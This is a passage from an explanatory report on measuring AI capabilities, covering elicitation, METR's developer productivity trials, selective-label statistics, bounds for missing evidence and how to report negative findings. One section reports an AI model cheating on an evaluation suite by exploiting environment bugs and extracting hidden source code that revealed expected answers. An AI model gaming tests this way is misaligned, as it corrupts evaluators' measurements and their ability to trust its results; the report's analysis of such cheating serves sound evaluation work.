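- Further work of the same kind would leave the score well short of the level that matters.

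She can check the last condition by recording the score on reserved tasks each week. Suppose it goes from 20% to 32%, 38%, 41% and 42.5%. Each gain is half the one before, so if the pattern continues, all future weeks together will add only 1.5 points. She can stop if the level that matters is 60%, but 45% is too close for her to be confident, especially since a few hundred tasks are too few to measure a difference of one or two points reliably.

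This projection applies only to more of the same work. Another month with Meta's original setup might have raised GPT-4 Turbo from 5% to 8%, and the weekly gains would have made further progress look just as unlikely. Before stopping, she should give someone who has not worked on the test a week to try a different approach. If the newcomer beats the team's best score on the reserved tasks by more than chance would explain, the team has to start counting again. If not, it can record the score with the date, budget and methods tried, and set a date for repeating the test when better methods are available.

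## Measuring capability when people choose where to use AI

A test team can elicit a model's best performance and still not know how much the model helps people in their ordinary work. Measuring this requires a field trial, in which people do real tasks with and without AI. But people choose whether to join the trial and which tasks to bring, and they may hold back the tasks they would least want to do without AI. The trial then has selective labels, because it has no results for the cases where AI would have helped most. METR had this problem in the second of two trials with software developers.

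### Randomising task by task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. The 16 participants were experienced contributors to large open-source projects. Each developer listed real tasks from a project, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they liked, or no AI if they expected no benefit. Otherwise they could not use generative AI.

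This is task-level randomisation. The coin flip did not depend on difficulty, so over many tasks the two groups should be about equally hard. Every developer also worked both with and without AI, so a fast programmer would shorten the times in both groups. And because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, they could not look more productive with AI by splitting one job into three.

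Across 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR asked them to split any task longer than two hours. METR therefore tested AI where human experts are strong, on tasks too short to include the long jobs that later agents can do unaided. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may still help in other settings, and that future models may help in this one.

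*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data and showed that it depends on the choice of average. METR's regression estimates the typical proportional change per task. A manager usually wants the change in total hours, where long tasks count for more. Suppose AI lengthens a one-hour task to 90 minutes and shortens a ten-hour task to five hours. The typical change (the geometric mean) is a 13% saving, but total hours fall by 41%. In METR's data, total hours rose by 24%.

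Lijo also found that the slowdown is less certain than METR's interval suggests. A method suited to small numbers of developers gives an interval for task time with AI that runs from 0.2% shorter to 41.6% longer. Since nobody did the same task both with and without AI, AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

Trials also need to measure errors. Lijo re-examines an experiment in which consultants attempted a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. That is about 47 minutes saved for each additional wrong answer. If correcting a wrong answer later takes longer than that, using the AI lost time overall. METR's first trial partly accounted for correction time, because other developers typically reviewed the code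 and the recorded times included any changes they asked for.

### Selection before the coin flip

By the time METR began its second trial in August 2025, more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task from a written request. The trial collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that AI changed working time by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new developers (−15% to +9%). The researchers consider the data an unreliable guide to AI's real effect.

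A coin flip makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it cannot correct for the tasks that developers never submitted. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

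METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Suppose a developer values her time at $100 an hour and is considering that 20-hour task. If she is assigned to work without AI, she must work 18 extra hours. METR would pay her $900 more than she values those hours at the old rate, and $900 less at the new one. Low pay therefore puts people off the tasks on which AI saves the most time. METR thinks that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay, but both changed between the trials, so their effects can't be separated using the results.

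After the coin flip, some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people abandon the longest no-AI tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short. Suppose eight no-AI tasks would take two hours each and two would take ten hours each, an average of 3.6 hours, while the same mix takes an average of 2.5 hours with AI. AI then saves 31% of the time. If the developers give up on the two long tasks, the no-AI average drops to two hours, and the work appears to take 25% longer with AI.

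Agents also made working time hard to record, because developers often did something else while an agent ran. If an agent runs for two hours and needs 20 minutes of a developer's attention, the developer could reasonably report either figure. Trials that time one task at a time may miss the benefit of running several agents at once. METR (2026) analysed the Claude Code records of seven of its staff and found that the person with the largest time saving had an average of at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

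METR (2026) concludes that the second trial's estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's effect on these developers. It thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers probably include the most active users of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves this trial's data out of its analysis because the tasks were selective and the times were unreliable.

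### How much the withheld tasks could matter

To see how large the error from withheld tasks might be, let w be their share of the time that all the work would take without AI. Then

true saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks.

Suppose w is 10% and AI cuts the withheld tasks to a tenth of their length. With METR's 18% saving on the submitted tasks, the true saving is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 90, or about 25%. This illustrates the possible size of the error but does not correct METR's result, because it depends on four assumptions:

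- Withheld tasks make up 10% of no-AI working time. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld something, and METR does not report how much work they withheld.
- AI cuts those tasks to a tenth. This matches the developer's example of 20 hours and two, which may be extreme.
- The 18% is accurate and refers to total hours. Its confidence interval includes zero, and METR calculated it as a typical change per task. Lijo puts the saving in total hours at 25% for the same developers, which would raise the result to 31.5%.
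- Developers were right about which tasks AI would speed up most.

The table shows the true saving under other assumptions about the withheld tasks, still using 18% for the submitted ones.

| Withheld share of no-AI time | If AI halves the withheld tasks | If AI cuts them to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| 10% | 21.2% | 25.2% |
| 20% | 24.4% | 32.4% |
| 30% | 27.6% | 39.6% |

The fourth assumption determines the direction of the correction. If AI made the withheld tasks take 19% longer, as it did for the tasks in the first trial, the true saving would be 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 19, or about 14%. Such a slowdown is hard to believe for a task that a developer has watched an agent finish in a tenth of the usual time, but developers may have withheld other tasks on little more than a hunch.

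Even an accurate figure for time saved can exceed the gain in useful work. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and making code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change, and she still splits her day equally, so she makes eight changes instead of four. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a gain of 33%. Her new day's work would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%. If she divides her time sensibly and judges AI's effect correctly, the value of her work rises by between 33% and 50%. In METR's second example, AI speeds up one kind of task fivefold, and the range is 67% to 200%.

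Perhaps nobody would have bothered with the developer's 20-hour task before AI. In that case, counting 18 hours as saved exaggerates what AI is worth to her employer. The task is still good evidence of capability, because the agent did 20 hours' worth of work. An evaluator should decide whether she is measuring value or capability before she corrects for missing tasks.

### Why self-reports cannot replace the trial

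Asking developers how much faster AI makes them would avoid the problem of missing tasks, but in the first trial it would have given an answer in the wrong direction. Developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

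METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR worded the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. METR examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. Two of them had public work it could check, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may be better calibrated because they know about the first trial, or they may be over-correcting for it.

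Self-reports still carry some information. The error of about 40 points comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools, so an evaluator cannot correct other people's answers by subtracting 40 points. Turning down paid work to keep using AI is stronger evidence than an opinion, because it costs developers money. But they may value AI for making work more pleasant as well as faster. One developer compared working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

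### What other designs repair and break

METR has proposed several changes to its study design, and evaluators can also use methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. Each option removes one source of error but has a drawback.

| Design | What it repairs | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | Participants cannot withhold tasks | The tasks may be unlike other work |
| Randomising by person | Nobody withholds a task to avoid its coin flip | More people refuse to join, and the trial needs more participants |
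| Short, intensive trial | More participants follow the rules to the end | Leaves out long projects and gradual learning |
| Higher pay | Fewer refusals and withheld tasks | Costs more, and may still not attract the heaviest users |
| Observational records | Nobody has to give up AI | The same work without AI has to be guessed |
| Running the system on real cases without using its output | Covers cases that people would not have given to AI | Does not show how people would use the output |
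| Limited release to a randomly chosen group | Nobody loses tools they already have | Covers only applicants, and the rest may benefit indirectly |

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants had eight hours of active working time, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. But the pilot measures only the gain over Opus 4.6, and METR would need at least one comparison with people who had no AI to measure the gain over unaided work.

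The result also covers a single task that a computer can score. An earlier fixed-task experiment shows why it is risky to generalise from such results. Programmers with AI took 56% less time to write a very basic web server, but Becker and colleagues object that this task is unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the models' training data.

Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) reports on three field experiments that randomised AI access by person, among 4,867 developers. Those given an AI assistant that suggested code completed 26% more tasks than the others. Results varied between the experiments. The number of completed tasks does not measure code quality, and it can also rise because people divide their work into smaller pieces. METR expects refusals to be a bigger problem under this design if people must give up AI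 for all their tasks, since many already object to giving it up for half.

Randomising by person avoids carry-over, where work done with AI affects later work done without it. If a developer uses an agent to understand a file on Monday, she will work faster on that file without AI on Tuesday, and the benefit of AI will look smaller than it was. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found that studies in which the same people worked both with and without AI commonly failed to account for this.

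A short trial makes it easier to keep participants to the rules, but they can postpone the tasks they most want AI for until it ends. Higher pay would make them less tempted to do so. The first trial involved about 490 hours of work, which would cost roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. Lijo calculates that a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks. At two hours each, those tasks would cost $405,000 at the old rate of $150 an hour or $135,000 at the new rate of $50, but the lower pay would leave the trial more exposed to selection.

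Money may not be enough to recruit teams inside an AI company for a long trial without AI. In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power to keep coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. A manager who believes those answers will not volunteer her team.

Observational records show what people do with AI when nobody restricts their use. METR used an AI judge to estimate, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, how long the work of seven of its staff would have taken unaided. The resulting speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as soft upper bounds, partly because people turn to Claude Code when they expect it to help. Epoch AI also treats its estimate from AI judges as an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. Selection therefore tends to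 inflate estimates based on such records, although it probably biased the estimate from METR's second trial downward.

Evaluators who use company-wide records must also decide what to count. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him.

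Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, give a reason to doubt that assumption, at least for ordinary companies. They used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, so they could compare changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. A larger share of code updates needed revision after firms adopted agents. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the amount of code rose by 30%, but the average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and the amount of completed software did not rise significantly. An evaluator who judged the agents by completed software would underestimate their capability, because code was waiting for human review.

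Firms also choose when to adopt AI, and may do so while hiring engineers or changing how they work. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Thomas points out in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that research methods, data and organisation may all have changed at the same time.

Running a system on every case without using its output prevents people's choices from affecting which cases are tested. An insurer could run an AI system on every claim for a month while its staff settle the claims as usual, without seeing the system's answers. It would then have results for the claims that staff would never have given to AI, at no risk to customers. This works only if someone can judge the answers independently of what the staff decided. If an officer refused a loan, for example, there would be no repayment record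 to check the system's answer against.

OpenAI's GDPval test comes close to this design. Models attempt professional tasks, and graders compare the drafts with an expert's own work. Lijo reports that an expert needs 404 minutes for a task on average and 109 minutes to review a draft, and that graders preferred GPT-5's draft 39% of the time. If an expert has to redo every task where graders didn't prefer GPT-5's draft, using GPT-5 makes her 1.12 times as fast. If every draft needs only trivial repairs, she is 3.56 times as fast. The test doesn't measure how long people take to repair the drafts, so it can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

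Developers could learn more from limited releases by choosing some recipients at random. Anthropic's partners for Claude Mythos Preview differ from most other organisations in too many ways for a fair comparison. If 100 suitable organisations applied for 50 places, the developer could draw lots and compare how many software flaws each group found over the next six weeks. Both groups would already have public AI tools, so the difference would measure the new model's advantage over those tools. The difference would understate that advantage if the winners repaired flaws in software that the losers also use. The developer would also have to screen applicants for possible misuse before the draw, and might decide that some, such as hospitals under attack, should get access without entering it.

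### Results that arrive late

A careful trial can be out of date by the time it is published. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors published a randomised biology trial with 153 novices that used models from mid-2025, which were by then about eight months old. If time horizons double every four months, they grow fourfold in eight months and about 19-fold in the 17 months from mid-2025 to the end of November 2026. Estimates of time-horizon growth come mainly from software tasks and may not apply to laboratory work, but they suggest that treating such a trial as evidence about current models is risky.

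If a trial shows that a model gives novices little help, that finding may no longer hold after the next release. A finding of substantial help is more likely to last, because newer models will probably help novices too.

An evaluator can make a trial useful for longer by also giving its models a short test in the same subject during the trial. Suppose the trial finds that the models helped people little, and they score 40% on the test. If a new model later scores 80%, the evaluator knows that the finding needs rechecking, but not how much it would change. Following METR's pilot, she can then compare the new model with an old one on a single fixed task, which takes days of participants' time instead of months.

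## Estimating and reporting when evidence is missing

An evaluator often has to publish an estimate while some developers refuse her access and some of her tests are unfinished. She can give a range that covers every possible value of the missing results, or she can make assumptions about those results and give a narrower range. Statisticians have several methods for estimating from incomplete data, and the more precise estimates need stronger assumptions.

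### Worst-case bounds

Suppose an evaluator has tested 70% of a group of systems, and the tested systems average 40%. If the untested systems would all score zero, the mean for the whole group is 0.7 × 40, or 28%. If they would all score 100%, it is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 100, or 58%. The true mean must lie between these figures, whatever the reason some systems were not tested. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, credit the economist Charles Manski with the foundational work on such bounds.

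The range is as wide as the share of missing systems, 30 points here. Information about the missing systems can narrow it. Suppose two-thirds of them are older versions of systems she tested, and she assumes these would average no more than 40%. The upper limit then falls to 0.7 × 40 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 100, or 46%.

Worst-case bounds are much less useful for estimating the best score in a group. If the highest tested score is 55% and even one system's score is missing, the best score could be anything from 55% to 100%.

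### Weighting by the chance of a test

Weighting gives a single figure, but the evaluator must know how likely she was to test each task. Suppose she has 50 routine tasks and 50 that her team thinks are hopeless. She tests 40 of the routine tasks, chosen at random, and the model succeeds at 16. She tests 10 of the others, also chosen at random, and it succeeds at 7. The raw success rate is 23 out of 50, or 46%.

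She had an 80% chance of picking any given routine task but only a 20% chance of picking any given hopeless one. Each routine result therefore stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 tasks, and each hopeless one for 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted rate is

(16 × 1.25 + 7 × 5) ÷ 100 = 55%.

The raw rate is lower because the team ran the fewest tests where it was wrongly pessimistic. The weighted rate is less stable, since one different result among the tasks it considered hopeless would move the rate by five points. The weighted rate's margin of error is about 14 points, so we can't conclude from this sample alone that the true rate is above 46%. If she had split the same 50 tests equally between the two groups, the margin would have been under ten points.

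Weighting fails for tasks she had no chance of testing, because she would have to divide by zero. Suppose 20 of the hopeless tasks need a biology laboratory she doesn't have, and she picks her ten from the other 30. Her seven successes now stand for 21 tasks, so the weighted rate for the 80 tasks she could have tested is 41 out of 80, or 51%. For all 100 tasks, even ignoring sampling error, she knows only that the rate is between 41% and 61%. If she reports 51% for the whole set, she is assuming that the model would succeed as often on the laboratory tasks as on the other 80.

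De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling such gaps with the experts' predictions, but that would work badly here. If the team had tested none of the hopeless tasks and counted all 50 as failures, it would have reported a success rate of 20%. Its results on the routine tasks would not have revealed the error. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' experiments with records from a child-welfare hotline, filling in missing outcomes made little or no difference to accuracy on the observed cases but could greatly change predictions for the others.

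Weighting also fails if people choose tests based on unrecorded information. If a colleague picks the ten hopeless tasks that look most promising, a 70% success rate on those ten probably overstates the rate for the other 40. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact results only under the same two conditions: every kind of case had some chance of being observed, and the recorded facts account for the selection.

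### Using differences between decision-makers

When several people decide which cases to accept, one may accept a case that another would have rejected. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences in a method called contraction, which compares an automatic rule with human decision-makers without guessing missing outcomes.

For example, a company might randomly divide similar tasks among its managers, who decide which ones to give to an AI system. The most willing manager gives it 90 of her 100 tasks, and a cautious one gives it 60 of his 100. The company wants to know whether an automatic rule would choose tasks better than the cautious manager. It starts with the willing manager's 90 tasks, for which it has results, and uses the rule to remove the 30 with the highest predicted risk. If the AI failed at 9 of the remaining 60 tasks and at 15 of the cautious manager's 60, the rule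 chose better.

Contraction can't assess a rule that would give the AI more than 90% of the tasks, because nobody has results for the 10% that even the willing manager held back. It is also less reliable if she handled few tasks. Its main limitation for estimating capabilities is that it measures how well someone chooses tasks for the AI, not how well the AI would do on all of them.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and offer a more formal approach. They treat the random assignment of cases as an instrumental variable, which means something that affects which outcomes people observe but has no other connection with those outcomes. With two decision-makers who each receive the same number of cases, their formula becomes

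success rate = difference in successes observed ÷ difference in cases tested.

Suppose two evaluators each receive 100 tasks at random. The first tests 80 and sees 44 successes, and the second tests 40 and sees 20. The formula gives (44 − 20) ÷ (80 − 40), or 60%, while the raw rate is 64 out of 120, or 53%. But if the first evaluator would test everything the second would, 60% is the success rate on the tasks only she would test. For the rate to be 60% across all 100 of her tasks, the model would have to succeed at 16 of the 20 she left out. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions behind an exact answer too strong and also derive bounds, which in this example run from 44% to 64%.

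The method is also difficult to apply to AI evaluation because it requires that the outcome not depend on who runs the test. Evaluators differ in how well they elicit a model's abilities, so a model may succeed at a task with one evaluator and fail with another. If a developer refuses access to every outsider, there are also no differences between outside evaluators to use. The method is better suited to a large company that randomly assigns similar work to its staff than to a government institute.

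### Limiting how far the missing cases can differ

Sensitivity analysis lets an evaluator choose an assumption between the two extremes of allowing any missing result and treating the missing cases like the rest. Rambachan and co-authors do this by setting limits on the difference between observed and unobserved cases with the same recorded features. For a simple average, the range is

observed mean ± share missing × largest difference allowed.

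If an evaluator has tested 70% of systems and their mean score is 40%, she can estimate a range for all systems by assuming that the untested systems' mean is within 20 points of the tested systems' mean. The overall mean is then between 34% and 46%. If she believes that developers withhold only their stronger systems, she can use 40% as the lower end.

She can also work backwards to find the breakdown level, the difference at which her conclusion would fail. For example, a claim that the whole group averages less than 50% fails if the untested systems average at least 33 points more than the tested ones, since 0.3 × 33.3 = 10. Readers can then debate whether a difference of that size is plausible. In the earlier example of ten systems, the three withheld ones were 40 points better, so the claim would have been false. Rambachan and colleagues did a similar calculation with loan applications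 to an Australian bank. A credit score seemed more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how large the unobserved differences would have to be to eliminate that gap.

Expert opinion can help set the limits if evaluators keep it separate from measurements. Shen, Huang and colleagues studied 2,497 cardiac arrest patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026). For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, often because doctors had withdrawn life support. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. The researchers treated the estimates as imperfect guesses and assessed prediction models separately on patients with known and unknown outcomes. Models that separated good from poor outcomes about equally well in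 the first group could give very different predictions for the second.

An AI evaluator could ask several experts how an untested model would probably perform and report their answers in a separate column from her test scores. If she averaged the two, readers couldn't tell how much of the result came from opinion. The experts may also share the pessimism that kept the model from being tested.

| Method | What the evaluator must assume | Where it suits AI evaluation |
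|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Nothing about the missing results | Averages with few missing systems or tasks |
| Weighting | She knows her chance of testing each case, and it is never zero | Tasks that she chooses partly at random |
| Contraction | Random assignment, and one decision-maker who accepts nearly everything | Comparing rules for when staff should use AI |
| Instrumental variables | Random assignment and equally skilled testers, plus a strong further condition for an exact answer | Large organisations with many testers |
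| Sensitivity analysis | A limit on how far the missing results differ | Withheld models and refused tests |

Sensitivity analysis is the most useful of these methods for withheld models, because it works even when evaluators had no chance of testing them. The papers on these methods apply them to areas such as bail, lending, insurance and health care. METR, an evaluation body, has published something close to worst-case bounds for one model.

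### Discarding runs is also selection

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

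| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Discarding disputed runs can bias the estimated success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly twice and getting stuck and cheating in the other eight runs. If the evaluator discards those eight, the success rate is 100%, although the model solved the task honestly in only 20% of its attempts. Counting cheating runs as failures could instead underestimate the model's ability, if it could have solved those tasks honestly. In METR's case, discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

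The first and last rows of the table work like worst-case bounds for the cheating runs, and they differ by a factor of about 24. These bounds are approximate, because each figure has its own sampling error and 270 hours is far beyond the lengths that METR's suite can measure reliably. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is reasonable, but the conclusion then depends on the developer's own scores and on the trend having continued. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would provide better evidence than any scoring rule.

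### What repeated failure rules out

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent run, the chance that ten runs all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%.

Ten failures in ten attempts rule out success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence, because with any higher rate the evaluator would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. For n failures in n attempts, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 45%, thirty with up to about 10%, and 300 with up to about 1%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's five failures on each of METR's two large software projects were therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 45% on either one.

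The limit applies only to the model, harness, prompt and budget that the evaluator used, and only if the runs were independent. If the same broken tool ruined all ten runs, they provide little more information than one failure, which rules out only success rates above 95%. If the model instead fails one attempt at each of ten randomly chosen tasks, the limit applies to its average success rate on tasks of that kind, but it might still solve a few such tasks every time.

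A low success rate can matter a great deal to someone who can keep trying. If the true rate is 5%, an evaluator who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 100 has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the attacker's chance of succeeding in 100 attempts is below 10%, the evaluator would need about 2,800 attempts without a success. Few programmes could run that many attempts on long tasks. She may learn more by reading the failed attempts to see how many of the necessary steps the model completed.

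### When a published estimate affects later evidence

If an institute reports that AI cannot plan laboratory experiments, users may stop asking it to, and other evaluators may drop the relevant tests. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) studies a similar loop. A lender uses a model to choose borrowers, people respond to its decisions, and the lender retrains the model on the outcomes. Earlier work had shown that, under certain conditions, retraining settles on a stable model if the lender sees every outcome. The paper shows that retraining can fail to settle if the lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts.

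In their example, 90% of applicants belong to one group and 10% to another, and everyone would repay. The lender starts with a slight preference for the smaller group, so it lends only to them and sees them all repay. Retraining then makes the preference as strong as the model allows, whereas a lender that saw all the outcomes would have dropped it. Nobody's behaviour changes, so the missing outcomes alone cause the failure.

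As a remedy, Valdrighi and colleagues give each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment rates and train the model against the worst case. The range can start at 0 to 100%, and earlier results can narrow it if repayment rates change only gradually from one model to the next. They prove that this method keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable one, though they can't guarantee that the model settles. In their lending experiments, the method did almost as well as retraining with every outcome.

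An evaluator without new test results can still use old ones cautiously. Suppose she estimated in June that the best available model succeeds at between 30% and 50% of a set of tasks, and she assumes that this figure never falls and rises by no more than five points a month. If she runs no new tests, her range in October should be 30% to 70%. The lower end remains useful, but the upper end soon becomes so high that readers learn very little from it.

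### What to put in the report

The evaluator should give readers enough information to see what is missing and to know when to stop relying on her estimate. Her report should include:

- The systems and tests she left out, with the reason for each, including any requests that a developer refused.
- Her elicitation effort, meaning the harnesses, prompts, attempts, tokens, extra training and staff time she used.
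- The number of runs she discarded or marked as invalid, and how the result changes if she scores them differently.
- A range, with the sampling error separate from the assumptions she made about missing evidence.
- An expiry date.
- The events that should trigger an earlier retest.

For a claim about the best current AI, she can calculate the expiry date from the rate of progress:

time to expiry = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable ratio).

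If time horizons double every four months and an evaluator can accept a true value up to 1.5 times her estimate, her claim expires after about 2.3 months. If she can accept a factor of two, it lasts four months. That period should be counted from the date of the test, because the report may come out weeks later. A finding about one fixed version of a model can last longer, since only better elicitation would overturn it.

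It should take less to trigger a retest when a negative finding rests on few runs. Wei shows that a decision-maker who values future results less than present ones should eventually stop testing an option that does badly, but should tolerate worse results while she has few observations. If she cares only about the average result over an unlimited period, she should always keep some chance of trying the option again. A firm choosing software for a one-year project is closer to the first case, and an institute that monitors AI indefinitely is closer to the second.

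An entry for a failed test might read: "The model failed all ten runs of the network-intrusion task. This rules out success rates above 26% with our harness and a limit of five million tokens per run. The developer refused us access to its newer internal model. This finding expires on 1 March, or when anyone reports a success on a comparable task." The evaluator can add a judgement about risk, but should keep it separate from the measurement. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range for the time horizon and separately judged the model a low-risk improvement.

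### Scoring old negative findings

A programme can learn how reliable its negative findings are by comparing them with later results. It has to establish why a finding no longer holds before counting it as an error, because a new model's success doesn't prove that an evaluator was wrong about an old one.

| What overturned the finding | What it reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A better method with the same model | Too little elicitation | GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows |
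| A withheld model that already existed | An omitted system, if the claim was about the best AI | Claims made in March 2026 without knowledge of Mythos Preview |
| A model trained later | An error only if the finding had not expired | A new release that passes last year's tests |
| A revised test | Possible measurement error | METR's 55% increase in its estimate for GPT-5 |

The last kind needs care, because the revised test may not be a better measure of the same thing. When METR (2026) introduced its new task suite, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A reviewer who treated every new figure as the truth would count the whole difference as error in the old estimates, even though it partly reflects the change of test.

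To score its findings fairly, the programme should publish each one with a probability. Suppose it publishes 40 negative findings and gives each a 5% chance of reversal, meaning that a better method later shows the same model succeeding. It should expect about two reversals. If there are eight, the programme was too confident, because eight or more would have a chance of less than one in a thousand if the 5% estimates were right. This assumes that the findings were independent, but if one faulty harness caused all eight reversals, the programme has learned mainly about that harness.

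The choice of findings to check can introduce its own selection bias, because reversals attract more attention than negative findings that still hold. The programme should therefore retest a random sample of its old findings, including positive ones. If it reviews only the claims that a model could not do something, every error it finds will be an under-estimate.

Estimating how often experts underestimate AI requires a complete list of their forecasts, including the ones that proved accurate or too high. Greenblatt's forecast of the speed-up in 2026 and the *Think Fast* forecast for models that don't write out their reasoning both underestimated progress, but two well-known misses don't show how common such errors are.

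### How large should a safety margin be?

A decision-maker may want to plan for a more capable system than the central estimate suggests, because underestimating a dangerous ability can do more harm than overestimating it. If each unit of underestimation causes a loss of U and each unit of overestimation causes a loss of O, she minimises her expected loss by planning for the value that the true figure has a U ÷ (U + O) chance of falling below. If underestimation is nine times as harmful per unit, she should plan for the 90th percentile.

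METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 75 to 350 minutes, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale around the central estimate of 162 minutes. If the uncertainty is normally distributed on that scale, the 90th percentile is about 268 minutes. A security team might plan for 268 minutes, while a firm that would be harmed equally by an overestimate and an underestimate would use 162. The evaluator should therefore publish the full range and let the people who know the consequences of each error choose the safety margin. If three people in turn each add 50% to be safe, the final figure is 3.4 times the original estimate, and the person who receives it may not know why.

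The margin should be larger when testing is less thorough. In the model by Bova and colleagues, where k is a constant detection rate, the estimate falls short by more than 3/k levels only about 5% of the time. On their ten-level scale, a margin of 3/k is 1.5 levels when k is 2 and six levels when k is 0.5. Adding six levels would trigger the strictest safeguards for almost any system. Evaluators can't yet measure k for real tests, so these figures are more useful for showing the value of thorough testing than for choosing a margin.

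Large margins also have drawbacks. A developer may delay a model that would have helped defenders repair software, and a government may assign its limited staff to the wrong threat. A firm may cut jobs because it expects the AI to do work that it can't. Repeated false alarms can also make officials less willing to act on a real one.

An over-estimate can also go uncorrected if it keeps people from using the system. If a developer withholds a harmless model because a safety margin put it above a danger threshold, nobody outside will see that it was harmless. A developer that withholds a model because of a margin should therefore set a date for a further controlled test and be as ready to lower the estimate as to raise it.
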